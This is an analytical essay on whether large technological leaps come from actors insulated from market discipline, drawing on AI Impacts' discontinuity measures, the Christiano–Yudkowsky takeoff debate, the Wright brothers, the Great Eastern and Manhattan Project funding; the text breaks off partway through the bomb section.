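# Do Large Technological Leaps Come from Actors Insulated from the Market?

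## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Most measures of technology improve in small steps. Ships get a little faster each decade and explosives a little stronger, and someone who plots the earlier records can usually guess the next one. Occasionally a single advance far exceeds the trend. The first atomic bombs did this, as did the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. These leaps interest people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) because a similar one in AI could give its owner a decisive advantage.

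Several of the best-known leaps were also made by people who did not have to satisfy a customer or an investor. Governments at war paid for some of these leaps. Others came from engineers with a grand idea, and ruined the people who paid for them. Such cases are the basis for the claim that large technological leaps tend to come from actors insulated from the market. The pattern may be real, or it may be an impression left by a few memorable stories, since a huge, ruinous project makes a better story than a firm that profited from a modest improvement. To find out, we need to define "leap" and "insulation" and specify which version of the claim we are testing.

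### How to measure a leap

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for what it can teach about AI, defines a *discontinuity* as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what its past trend would have predicted. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

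The size of a jump is easiest to calculate when the earlier trend is linear. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, a field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once counts as having no jump.

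Many technologies grow by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount. For such an exponential trend, growing at rate g, the same calculation becomes:

years of jump = ln(new value / trend value) / g

The trend value is the level the old trend would have reached by the date of the new advance, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm converts the ratio into an amount of growth, and dividing by g converts that growth into years.

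The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier records, as an invented example shows. Suppose the strongest crane in the world lifts 100 tonnes in year 0 and 200 tonnes in year 50, and a new crane lifts 1,000 tonnes in year 60. If the trend is exponential, a doubling in 50 years makes g equal to ln(2)/50, or about 0.0139. The trend would have reached 230 tonnes by year 60, so the jump is ln(1,000/230)/0.0139, or 106 years. But the same two early records also fit a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a date at which it would become infinite.

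| Curve drawn through the two early records | Trend value in year 60 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 2 tonnes a year | 220 tonnes | 390 years |
| Exponential, about 1.4% a year | 230 tonnes | 106 years |
| Hyperbola, infinite in year 100 | 250 tonnes | 30 years |

The three curves give nearly the same value for year 60 but different dates for when the old trend would have reached 1,000 tonnes, and the size of the jump depends on that date. On the hyperbola, no crane built in year 60 could be more than 40 years early, however large it was. Real cases are just as sensitive to the choice of curve. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the *Great Eastern* around 400 years ahead of trend on a straight line or an exponential, but 11 to 13 years ahead on the hyperbola that the growth of British warships resembled.

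AI Impacts chooses the past trend partly by rule and partly by judgement. Its researchers assume a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly follow something else, and lean towards the exponential when in doubt. They calculate the growth rate from the first and last records of the chosen period. They call a jump moderate if it is worth more than ten years of progress on the past trend, and large if it is worth more than a hundred. They call it *robust* if it is a clear departure from an established trend rather than a stray point in noisy data. Grace counted ten *large robust discontinuities*.

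The growth rate in the denominator also bears on the question of who makes leaps. The invented crane stands at a little over four times its exponential trend. In a field that improves by 40 per cent a year, the same ratio would equal a little over four years of progress, and a jump of a century would require an improvement of about 400 trillion times. Almost all jumps of a century therefore occur in fields that had been moving slowly. Some fields move slowly because they are physically hard, others because nobody expects to earn much by speeding them up. A list of century-long jumps will therefore lean towards measures the market had neglected, regardless of who the inventors were.

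Whether a technology counts as having jumped also depends on the measure. A new cotton gin might change the cotton ginned per worker, the cost of ginning, the number of injuries or the price of cotton, and it could produce a jump in one of these while barely changing the others. With enough ingenuity, one can always find a measure that jumps, so AI Impacts excludes contrived ones, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street during the period when the household discovered a cheap grocery. It also excludes firsts, because every invention has one. The first scooter took the number of scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. This exclusion will matter for the Wright brothers, whom people often cite in this argument.

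### Who counts as insulated

*Commercial discipline* is the pressure to stop or shrink a project that customers will not pay for or investors will not keep funding. This pressure has four parts: customers can decline to buy, investors can decline to fund the next stage, rivals can take away sales by offering something better or cheaper, and the budget can run out, which ends a project even if nobody has decided to stop it.

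An actor can escape some of these pressures and still feel others. A monopoly has customers and shareholders but no rivals. A war ministry sells nothing, but an enemy may develop the technology first. A hobbyist answers to nobody but has limited money. Insulation from the market is so a matter of degree, and two insulated actors may have little in common.

Actors differ in what they want and who pays if they lose. An *indifferent* actor pursues an aim other than profit, such as fame, victory or the satisfaction of having done it, and accepts the loss. A *shielded* actor has someone else to cover its losses, such as a state, a parent company or a patron. A *mistaken* actor expects a profit and is wrong. A *disciplined* actor needs a profit, bears its own losses, and gives up a project once the likely income no longer justifies the cost.

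One actor can fit several of these categories at once. An engineer who cares only about building the largest machine in the world and persuades a rich friend to pay for it is both indifferent and shielded. If the friend expects a return, the friend is mistaken. A company can be disciplined in its main business while shielding a laboratory.

Actors who wrongly expected a profit are the most likely to spoil the test. Someone who sank a fortune into a doomed machine was exposed to the market, even if they look insulated in hindsight. Market feedback came late because a large project spends most of its money before it has any customers. Counting every loss-making leap as the work of an insulated actor would make the claim true of all commercial failures by definition, and would teach us nothing about insulation. The classification should therefore rest on what the actor wanted and who stood to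 lose before the outcome was known, which letters, prospectuses and budget papers can show but the final accounts can't.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Leaps come from insulated actors" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next.

The claim can be about *share*, meaning that most large leaps came from insulated actors. Testing it requires a list of leaps, chosen without regard to who made them, and a fair description of who made each. Such a list is hard to compile. AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions, gathered from social media, personal contacts, image searches for abrupt graphs and a bounty, and it warns that the result is heavily skewed towards discontinuities. That skew does not in itself affect the share claim, which is only about leaps. But the suggestions will over-represent states and eccentrics if people remember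 pyramids and superweapons more readily than a sudden improvement in some industrial process.

The claim can be about *rate*, meaning that insulated actors produce leaps more often per attempt than actors disciplined by the market. Testing this requires counting all the attempts, including those that failed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 ambitious projects produced ten leaps, and that insulated actors made seven of them. If insulated actors ran 300 of the projects, they succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent for everyone else, and the rate claim is true. If they ran 900, they succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for everyone else, and the rate claim is false. The ten leaps are the same in both cases, so studying them alone can't show whether the rate claim is true.

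The figure of 300 or 900 is a base rate, meaning how common something is in the whole group, and it is usually missing. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates a related quantity, the proportion of technologies that have ever leapt. Of 50 technologies, 12 showed a big discontinuity in the author's judgement. The author estimates that if a third of those survived closer study, four in 50 would have a large and robust one; a commenter on the post found this reasonable but possibly too high. This is a useful check on how rare leaps are, but it does not supply the denominator for the rate claim, because it counts technologies, and a single technology may have had dozens of failed projects behind it. Attempts are also hard to define. Two brothers with a glider and a government with a weapons programme would each count as one, so a serious comparison would also look at leaps per unit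 of money.

Finally, it can be a claim that insulation *causes* leaps, so that the same people working on the same problem would have been less likely to make one if their work had needed to pay for itself. Even a perfect count of attempts would not establish this. States have more money than most firms, and the money rather than the insulation may produce the leaps. States may also pick the problems where a leap is physically possible. Or the prospect of a leap may attract the patron. To test the claim, we would need to compare similar projects whose insulation differs for some unrelated reason, such as when a government sells a laboratory to balance its budget or a funder with too many good applicants draws lots.

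A causal claim should also come with a mechanism, and insulation could work in two quite different ways. It might make people more inventive by giving them time and permission to fail, or it might only free them from having to justify the expense. AI Impacts, in a review of patterns in technological advances, observes that many record ships and buildings seem to have come about because someone had the means and the desire, with materials and methods that were already available. Any sufficiently rich person could have made such a leap earlier, but nobody had because it wasn't worth the money. If insulation works in this second way, societies with more leaps should also have more expensive failures, in roughly the same places.

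### The dispute behind the question

The modern form of the question comes from an argument about AI. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether machine intelligence would arrive abruptly. Hanson expected gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the gradualist side was later taken up by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AGI would come as a widely spread, continuous acceleration rather than a breakthrough within a small group. He and Yudkowsky debated this at length in writing in 2021, and their argument widened to the history of technology in general.

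Christiano's reasoning is economic. He regards it as a strong empirical regularity that making a technology valuable generally takes a great deal of work, and he holds a little less firmly that more people do the work where the returns are large. If both are true, somebody has already found the easy improvements in any field with serious money in it. A slightly worse version of any important invention will also exist beforehand, because it is easier to build and already worth having. If a machine that could transform the world costs a certain sum, then half that sum would have bought something very lucrative a little earlier, and someone would have spent it. Progress on the things people pay for should therefore look smooth, and smoother as the field grows.

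He accepts that sudden jumps sometimes happen. Features that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly because the easy gains are still available. Small fields can jump when a large organisation arrives and spends far more than the hobbyists before it, which is how he explains AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. He would be surprised if a project with a modest research budget produced something worth vastly more than it cost in an area where others had been looking hard.

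The history of first versions gives this view some support. AI Impacts found that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. The clearest exception AI Impacts knows of is the atomic bomb. A firm that needs revenue has little reason to build something of so little use, but someone who wants it for its own sake may build it anyway. On this account, insulated people do reach new technologies first, but this matters little because a whole industry then has to form before the technology is any good.

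### What the Wright brothers show

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, tried to paraphrase Christiano's view of the aeroplane. In his version, plenty of people could see that something like a flying machine was possible but would not make them rich, so they sensibly left it alone. The Wright brothers pursued it because they had unusual non-monetary goals. Bensinger said this was a guess and might be wrong. Christiano's reply discussed the amount of work involved and did not address motive, so the strong version, in which indifference to money explains the invention, is Bensinger's wording and not quite Christiano's position.

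As a description of the brothers in 1900, it is accurate. In May of that year, Wilbur Wright wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer who had studied flight for years, that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" and expected this to cost him more money, "if not my life". He added that he kept nothing secret because he believed the inventor of the first flying machine would make no financial profit. He may have emphasized this because he was asking an eminent stranger for advice, and an open-handed amateur is more likely to get it than a businessman. But the way the brothers funded their work also suggests that they were indifferent to profit. In a 1930 letter, now in the Shapell manuscript collection, Orville Wright stated that the two of them alone had financed all their experiments. This also means they were not shielded from financial risk, since they had no backer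 and their savings could have run out.

By January 1908 the Wright brothers had something to sell, and Wright (1908), again in a letter to Chanute, complained that army officials doubted whether an aeroplane could be practical. He thought the question of price would have been settled quickly if the officials had been sure. He also reckoned that if the French aviator Farman died in a fall, the damage to the brothers' own prospects would run to thousands of dollars. Within eight years the brothers had gone from expecting nothing to having customers, rivals and a price, so whether they belong on the list of insulated actors depends on the year.

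It is also doubtful that the Wright brothers belong on a list of leaps. Their machine was the first powered aeroplane to fly, and AI Impacts sets aside firsts of this kind. It would also have done poorly on a measure that already had a trend, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace notes that the Wright Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as even a moderate jump. Early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Their speed and range improved year by year until 1919, when they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed for the crossing. The record speed for the crossing then jumped by a factor of about four.

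That case shows how hard it can be to attribute a leap to a particular actor. Two pilots made the crossing in a modified bomber, for a newspaper's prize, but other people had made most of the progress behind the jump over the previous sixteen years. That progress became visible all at once because only complete crossings count towards the record, and an aeroplane that can fly nine-tenths of the way across an ocean doesn't qualify.

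### Thresholds and secrets

Yudkowsky's case against Christiano rests partly on thresholds such as the one for a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last and grows if it is 1.001 times. Two reactors on either side of this threshold are almost identical in design but have very different outputs. Yudkowsky concedes that one can always find a predecessor that was nearly there, since even the first reactor to sustain a reaction was slightly short of doing so an hour earlier. But knowing this doesn't help if the predecessor did almost nothing. Smooth progress in the design does not guarantee smooth progress in the effect, and no amount of investment can move a physical threshold.

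Yudkowsky's other argument concerns what investors know. He uses the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for facts that people could discover but mostly haven't. Christiano's reasoning holds only if the important facts are common knowledge, so that investors can direct money towards them in proportion to their value. Yudkowsky thinks this happens in a few industries, such as chip-making, where there are many competitors and they share an idea of the next step. In other industries, he thinks, investors have a wide range of possibilities to fund and put no money into most of them. In 1903, for example, total spending on transport was enormous, but hardly any of it went into gliders. Bensinger added that even a perfectly efficient market cannot price a fact of physics that no one has discovered.

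On this reading, the Wrights succeeded because they knew how to approach the problem. They concentrated on control, flew kites and gliders, and built a wind tunnel to collect their own data when the published figures proved unreliable. This reading has some merit, but the 1900 letter complicates it. Wright held that flight chiefly needed skill rather than machinery, and said that most practical experimenters agreed. If the brothers had a secret, they found it after that letter, and they found it because they were willing to spend years looking for something they did not expect to sell. Motive and secret both played a part, and a single case cannot show which mattered more.

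Critics of Christiano point to a harder problem, which is how to define a "field". In 1900 almost nobody worked on heavier-than-air flight, but a fair number of people worked on flight as a whole, which included balloons and airships. After any leap, a defender of smooth progress can define the field narrowly around the winner and say it was uncrowded. The fair reply is that progress really is jumpier in narrow fields than in broad ones, because the jumps average out across a broad field. That reply saves the theory from contradiction, but the theory is testable only if someone defines the field and counts the people in it before looking at the result.

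Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky was arguing about insulation itself, so the implications drawn here are inferences from their views. If Christiano is right, leaps should cluster in small fields and in features that nobody was paying for. People working there will tend to be indifferent to the market or shielded from it, because there is little money to be made. The share claim would then be true, but the causal claim would be mostly false, because neglect would make the leaps possible. An insulated actor who entered a crowded field would have no advantage over the firms already there unless it outspent them all. If Yudkowsky is right, a leap goes to whoever finds the secret or reaches the threshold, which could be a profitable company as easily as a crank or an army. Insulated actors should then make up about the same share of those who make leaps as of those who try unusual things.

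The strongest evidence against Christiano's view would be a large jump by a firm subject to market discipline, on a measure that customers already cared about, in a field that was crowded however one reasonably drew its boundaries. A long run of leaps that included no such case would count against Yudkowsky's view, provided that such firms had also been trying.

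## The Great Eastern: a ship forty years too large for its trade

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's letters and reports show that he and his backers mostly expected the *Great Eastern* to make money, although it looks more like one man's whim than any of the other nine large jumps on Grace's list. Brunel was the engineer of the Great Western Railway and of two earlier record-breaking steamships. Grace writes that, as far as she can tell, the *Great Eastern* existed because its designer thought it would be good, and she calls the investment apparently erroneous and unforced. If Brunel had built the ship without caring whether it paid, it would support the claim that leaps come from people who ignore the market.

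### The case for size

In the early 1850s, a steamship could not carry enough coal to reach India or Australia without refuelling. Repeated stops made the voyage slow and expensive. Brunel's solution was a ship big enough to carry coal for the whole voyage.

The argument is that doubling every dimension of a ship multiplies its capacity by eight, but the coal it burns per mile at the same speed by only about four, because the water's resistance depends mostly on the area of the hull. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coal for an Atlantic crossing fills a third of a ship. A voyage four times as long would need four-thirds of the ship's capacity, more than it could hold. On a ship of twice the length, width and depth, coal for the long voyage would fill two-thirds of the space, leaving a third for passengers and cargo.

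Brunel had already won this argument once, in the 1830s, when critics doubted that a steamer could cross the Atlantic and have room for anything but coal. His *Great Western* then did so as an ordinary trading voyage. "Nothing more novel is proposed now," he told the directors of the Eastern Steam Navigation Company in June 1852. He promised them twice as many passengers and two or three times the cargo, carried in about half the time, for the same capital and fuel costs.

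Wood could not have supported such a hull. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) describes two wooden frigates of 1858, each about 335 feet long, whose seams opened under the strain of their length. Brunel built his hull of iron, like a bridge girder, with two skins joined by plates running along the ship. He wrote that with iron available, size was "limited only by the extent of demand for freight" and by the ports a ship had to use, both of which turned out to matter a great deal.

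### Finding the money

Brunel had already proposed a smaller version of the idea in 1851, when the Australian Mail Company asked him what ships to buy. He recommended steamers of 5,000 to 6,000 tons, which would need to take on coal only at the Cape. Some of the directors refused to consider the proposal.

The Eastern Steam Navigation Company had more reason to listen. According to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *Great Eastern*, its founders had counted on a government mail contract, but in March 1852 the contract went to their rival P&O, even though P&O had asked for more money. That left the company without a purpose. Its board adopted Brunel's scheme in July. The chairman and several directors then resigned, and some shareholders withdrew. Brunel helped to replace them, and by 1854 he could write that he had persuaded more than half of the current directors to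 join.

He and two colleagues then placed 40,000 shares of £20 each, for a nominal capital of £800,000. Shareholders paid in instalments, and the first, of £3 a share, had raised £120,000 by December 1853. That month the company contracted John Scott Russell, a naval architect with a yard at Millwall on the Thames, to build the hull and the paddle engines. James Watt and Company was to build the engines for the screw propeller.

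Brunel had assured the directors that the tenders fully confirmed his calculations, but the hull tender was weak evidence for them. Russell was the only builder to tender for the hull, and he had based his price on Brunel's figures and assumed that the company would eventually order two ships.

The contract capped what the company would pay, so in principle Russell had to cover any overrun. Russell and Charles Geach, a director whose firm supplied the iron, also took part of their payment in the company's shares, so both had a financial stake in the ship's success.

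Russell could not bear the risk of a fixed price. On New Year's Day 1855 he told Brunel that his bank had refused him further credit, and in February 1856 he stopped paying his creditors, owing £122,940 against assets of £100,353. By then the company had paid him £292,295, including payments for extra work, and only £40,000 of the original estimate for the hull was left. Three-quarters of the work on the hull remained, according to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications. Because Russell was insolvent, the fixed price no longer protected the company, which had to finish the ship itself.

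### The launch

A normal launch, stern first down a slope, would have put the bow about 40 feet in the air. Russell therefore built the ship parallel to the river, and Brunel planned to move it sideways on two cradles that slid over iron rails. He first intended to install enough hydraulic presses to push it all the way down. To save money, he settled for a few presses to start it moving and chains hauled from the river to pull it the rest of the way. He later called this decision "an unwise attempt to economise".

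The holders of the mortgage on Russell's yard were charging the company heavily to stay there, so Brunel agreed to attempt the launch on 3 November 1857. The ship slid a few feet and stopped. A spinning windlass threw its crew into the air, and one of them later died. For the next three months chains snapped, anchors dragged and presses burst, while the ship moved towards the water a few feet at a time, on some days at an inch a minute. It floated on 31 January 1858. The launch cost £170,000, a third of Brunel's estimate for the entire ship.

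The company could not raise the money to fit the ship out. Late in 1858 its backers formed a successor, the Great Ship Company, which bought the vessel for £160,000. The new company's capital was £340,000 according to one account and £330,000 according to Scripoworld's *Great Ship Company Ltd*, a record of old share certificates. Shareholders in the original company received a credit of £2 10s. per £20 share towards shares in the new one. The auction house Christie's puts the ship's total cost at almost £1,200,000, more than twice the original estimate.

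### How big a jump it was

There is no long record of ship sizes, so AI Impacts uses the Royal Navy's largest battleships as a proxy. It measures them by builder's old measurement, a formula that estimates a ship's capacity from its length and width. By this measure the *Great Eastern* came to about 22,990 tons, while the largest British warship of 1852 came to 3,759. That puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years early on an exponential trend but only 11 years early on a hyperbolic one, the most that curve allowed. Using weight instead gives 407 years on the exponential trend, so the formula does not explain the result.

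Warships may be the wrong comparison. The *Great Eastern* was about six times the size of the biggest warships, and a sixfold increase equals 416 years of growth only if the trend was rising by about 0.4 per cent a year. AI Impacts defends its choice by pointing out that the *Persia*, an 1856 liner that was then the largest ship in the world, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. This shows that the two kinds of ship had reached a similar size, but not that they had been growing at a similar rate.

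Passenger steamers had been growing much faster. The *Great Western* of 1838 measured about 1,340 gross tons, a unit of enclosed volume, and the *Persia* about 3,300, which works out at 5 per cent a year. On that trend the *Great Eastern*, at 18,915 gross tons, was about 33 years early. This estimate is rough because the trend rests on only two ships, but it would move the ship from AI Impacts' large category to its moderate one. It is also close to the time that passed before a larger ship was built. The first longer ship was the *Oceanic* in 1899, 41 years after the *Great Eastern*'s launch, and the first of greater gross tonnage was the *Celtic* in 1901.

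Part of the jump came from better engineering, which others soon used. HMS *Warrior*, an armoured iron warship of 1860, was 77 years ahead of the navy's trend, and some historians credit Russell with its design. But the *Warrior* was only about a quarter of the size of the *Great Eastern*. The navy wanted big ships and could pay for them, but it did not want one as big as the *Great Eastern*.

### The wrong ocean

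The Great Ship Company decided to start on the North Atlantic, where it hoped to earn some money before trying the route to the East. Ordinary steamers could already carry enough coal to cross the Atlantic, so the ship's size lost its main advantage. Brunel had conceded this in 1855, although he thought the ship's speed and accommodation would still give it almost a monopoly on such routes.

The Great Eastern had room for 4,000, but it carried 35 paying passengers and a crew of 418 on its first crossing to America, in June 1860. Its owners had expected to take in $700,000 from the visit. According to AI Impacts, they took in $120,000 while paying $5,000 a day in interest.

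In September 1859, before the ship had ever crossed the Atlantic, a water heater exploded on the way down the Channel, blowing a funnel into the air and killing several firemen. Business improved during 1861, but that September an Atlantic gale tore off both paddlewheels and broke the rudder. The following August the ship struck an uncharted rock near Long Island. It was so large that, when fully loaded, it could not use the usual entrance to New York, so the captain was approaching through Long Island Sound. The rock opened a gash about 80 feet long in the outer skin, but the inner one held and most of the passengers landed without knowing that anything was wrong. Engineers had to patch the hull while it was afloat, working inside a wooden chamber fastened to its side.

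In October 1863 The Spectator reported that the ship had earned £37,308 that season and spent £57,308, and that the directors were giving up. The magazine suggested anchoring it off the Isle of Wight as a floating hotel for invalids. It concluded that the ship had illustrated the Brunels' "grasp of design and ruined her shareholders".

The ship might not have done better on the route it was built for, because harbours would have been a difficulty there too. It needed 30 feet of water when loaded, and the pilots Brunel consulted about the Hooghly, the river that leads to Calcutta, gave estimates of 21 to 24 feet for the greatest usable depth. Brunel planned for the ship to arrive light, after burning the outward coal, and to stop at Diamond Harbour, well below the city. The Spectator thought the ship could not enter the river at all. Nobody tested this, because the *Great Eastern* never ran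 a passenger service to the East.

Demand was probably the greater obstacle. Grace reports that the ship apparently never filled its holds, and that there was never enough demand for the eastern service either. Geometry makes a large ship cheaper per ton of capacity, but the owner's income depends on how much it actually carries. To fill the ship, four thousand passengers would have had to want to leave in the same week, whereas several smaller ships with the same total capacity could have offered a choice of dates. Better engines were another way to save coal. In 1866 the Liverpool shipowner Alfred Holt sent a steamer of little more than 2,000 tons about 8,500 miles to Mauritius without refuelling, using engines that expanded the same steam twice.

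The ship sold at auction for £25,000, about 2 per cent of its original cost. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Leviathan Great Eastern*, the Telegraph Construction and Maintenance Company bought it in 1865. But according to Scripoworld, the buyer was the Great Eastern Steamship Company, in 1864. The telegraph company seems to have hired the ship from these owners, many of whom had invested in it before. It did well for them by laying telegraph cables, including one across the Atlantic, and was a reasonable investment at £25,000. Its last owners sold it for scrap in 1887, for £16,000 according to MaritimeQuest's *Great Eastern (1858)*.

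### Did Brunel ignore the market or misread it?

Some evidence suggests that Brunel did not care much about profit. He told Russell to design everything for the best possible result first and to consider economy afterwards. He wrote that his stake in the ship was professional, "not mere pecuniary risk", and that he had never devoted himself so completely to anything. He admitted that he would not have begun had he foreseen the work involved, but said that he never flinched once he had started. A man with these priorities may well continue a project after it stops making financial sense.

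Brunel's conduct in choosing the ship's size is better evidence, and it points the other way. In March 1853 he gave a committee of directors the costs of four designs, between 609 and 730 feet long. They compared likely receipts with spending, allowed for interest on the capital, and chose the 663-foot design, which needed the least depth of water. Someone who simply wanted the biggest ship in the world would have fought for the 730-foot design. Brunel also found a way to leave out 40 tons of unnecessary iron, and noted that this saved £1,200 at once and would earn at least £3,000 a year in extra freight.

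Brunel seems to have been careful about everything except the number of customers. In a letter of July 1852, he reported that all the "mercantile men" agreed freight was certain if goods could reach the East in thirty to thirty-five days, but added that he was only quoting the directors on this point and that his own opinion covered the mechanical side. He and the directors were relying on each other. Most of the directors who doubted the scheme had resigned, and Brunel had recruited many of their replacements.

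The investors seem to have wanted a profit and misjudged their chances of making one. They bought shares in a commercial company, and no state or patron was ready to cover their losses. The ss Great Britain Trust's *SS Great Eastern*, dated November 1858, when the second company was just getting started, is a printed estimate of one year's spending and "minimum earnings". It suggests that the second company's investors also wanted to see figures, or at least that somebody expected them to. Some investors may have bought shares because they admired Brunel, and their motives are harder to establish than his, but nothing suggests that they set out to lose money.

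Brunel and his shareholders were therefore mistaken actors, though Brunel was also somewhat indifferent to the market. Commercial discipline bankrupted the first company and closed the second, but only after they had built the *Great Eastern*.

### How errors alone can produce a leap

Even if most people who considered such a ship would have rejected it, the one who went ahead may have cared about profit and just been unusually wrong about whether the ship would make one.

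Suppose 20 builders each consider a giant ship that would lose £30,000 whoever built it, but none of them knows this. Each estimates the profit, and the estimates are correct on average but have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £20,000. Each will build only if he expects a profit.

To expect a profit, a builder must overestimate by more than 30, or 1.5 standard deviations. The chance of this is 6.7 per cent for any one builder. The chance that all 20 decide against the ship is 0.933 to the power of 20, or 25 per cent, so there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one expects a profit.

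| Number of builders | Chance that at least one expects a profit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 50 | 97% |

In this example, a builder who expects a profit expects about 9 on average, but he will lose 30. A ruinous ship is the likely result even though everyone wanted to make money and used a method that was sound on average. An observer who saw only the ship could easily believe that its builder had never cared about the cost.

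This effect is closely related to what economists call the *winner's curse*. When oil companies bid for drilling rights to a piece of seabed, the highest bid tends to come from whichever company has most overestimated the oil, so the winner often pays too much. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a more general version, the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people could each take some action alone, such as publishing a hazardous discovery, and each acts on their own judgement of whether it would do good. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, so the action happens more often than it should, even if all of them mean well. Unlike a hazardous publication, which can hurt everybody, an excessive bid mainly hurts the company that made it. The *Great Eastern* was closer to the winner's curse, since the losses fell mostly on people who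 had chosen to invest.

Brunel's search for backers fits this pattern, because he needed only one board to agree. The directors of the Australian Mail Company refused a much smaller ship, but they could not stop him from taking a larger one to another board. When directors of the second company objected, they left and he found replacements.

The numbers in the example are invented, and two of its assumptions may overstate the chance of a leap. It assumes that the builders' errors are independent, but engineers read the same reports and talk to one another. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the chance that someone expects a profit falls from 75 to about 41 per cent. The chance also depends on the assumed size of the loss. With a loss of 60 and the same errors, it is under 3 per cent, so projects that would lose a modest amount should be much more common than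 projects that would lose an enormous one. However, people also estimate badly when they have nothing similar to go by. If doubling the loss also doubles the typical error, the chance returns to 75 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to the others' conclusions. In the example, the average of all 20 estimates has a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so builders who pooled their estimates would almost never build the ship. A share issue does not pool opinions this way. Brunel needed money only from people who believed him, and those who thought the *Great Eastern* would fail could do no more than decline to buy its shares.

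## The atomic bomb and the first intercontinental missile: leaps paid for by states at war or preparing for it

Unlike the shareholders of the *Great Eastern*, who wanted a profit, the governments that paid for the first atomic bomb and the first intercontinental missile wanted weapons. They had no customers to please or investors to repay, so they were indifferent to the market, and they shielded the companies and engineers who did the work from it. If insulation from the market produces leaps, its effect should be easy to see in these two cases.

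### The decision to build the bomb

President Franklin Roosevelt learned in late 1939 that it might be possible to make a weapon from uranium, but for nearly two years his government spent very little on it. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research in different countries, in mid-1941 the official uranium committee planned a six-month programme costing $583,000, but the body that controlled its funds approved $241,000.

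That summer a British committee concluded that a bomb was almost certainly feasible. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, took its findings to Roosevelt in October. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to begin production without further permission. In November an American review estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt approved the review's findings in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

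The hard part was getting the explosive. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form the bomb needed, and it is chemically identical to the rest. The alternative was plutonium, which a nuclear reactor can make from ordinary uranium. By May 1942 Bush's deputy, the chemist James Conant, had counted five ways of producing uranium-235 or plutonium that seemed about equally likely to work. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the project, gives the estimated cost of taking all five to production as $500 million.

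Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* describes Conant's choice between funding a single method, which might produce no bomb, and funding several at once. Conant chose several, mainly because he feared Germany. He reasoned that if several methods looked workable to the Americans, the Germans would probably find one too, and "three months' delay might be fatal". He also admitted to Bush that scientists whose method lost out might complain in public. Roosevelt approved the plan in June, asking only whether Bush had the money.

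In December 1942 the government committed itself to three full-size plants, each using a different method. Groves (1945), the general in charge, explains in his memorandum *Atomic Fission Bombs* that the planners expected at least one method to fail. None did, and none proved so much better that the planners could safely abandon the others. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the cost of each method.

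| Route | How it worked | Cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Pumps forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which uranium-235 passed slightly more easily | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnetic field bent the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply | $478 million |
| Graphite reactors | Neutrons turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists could extract | $390 million |
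| Heavy-water plants | These supplied a substitute in case graphite failed in the reactors | $27 million |
| Thermal diffusion | Uranium-235 gathered at the top of a pipe between a hot and a cold surface | $16 million |

The planners had dropped a sixth candidate, the centrifuge, in late 1942. They eventually ran the three uranium processes in series, with the two diffusion plants feeding partly enriched material to the electromagnetic one. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80 per cent of the money went on plants that produced the explosive material and 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

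The Manhattan Project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. A complete yearly breakdown by plant does not seem to exist, but Brookings names 1944 as the most expensive year, and Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure* puts the peak in mid-1944. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the peak in 1946. That cannot be right for calendar years, because total spending was about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, leaving only about $300 million for that year.

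### What a company could not have justified

Trying several methods at once saves time but costs more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four methods has a 50 per cent chance of working, costs $100 million and takes three years to try. Trying them one by one and stopping at the first success costs $188 million on average, while trying all four together costs $400 million. Either way, the chance that at least one works is 94 per cent. But the one-by-one approach takes an average of 5.2 years when it succeeds, while the parallel approach takes three, so the extra $212 million saves a little over two years.

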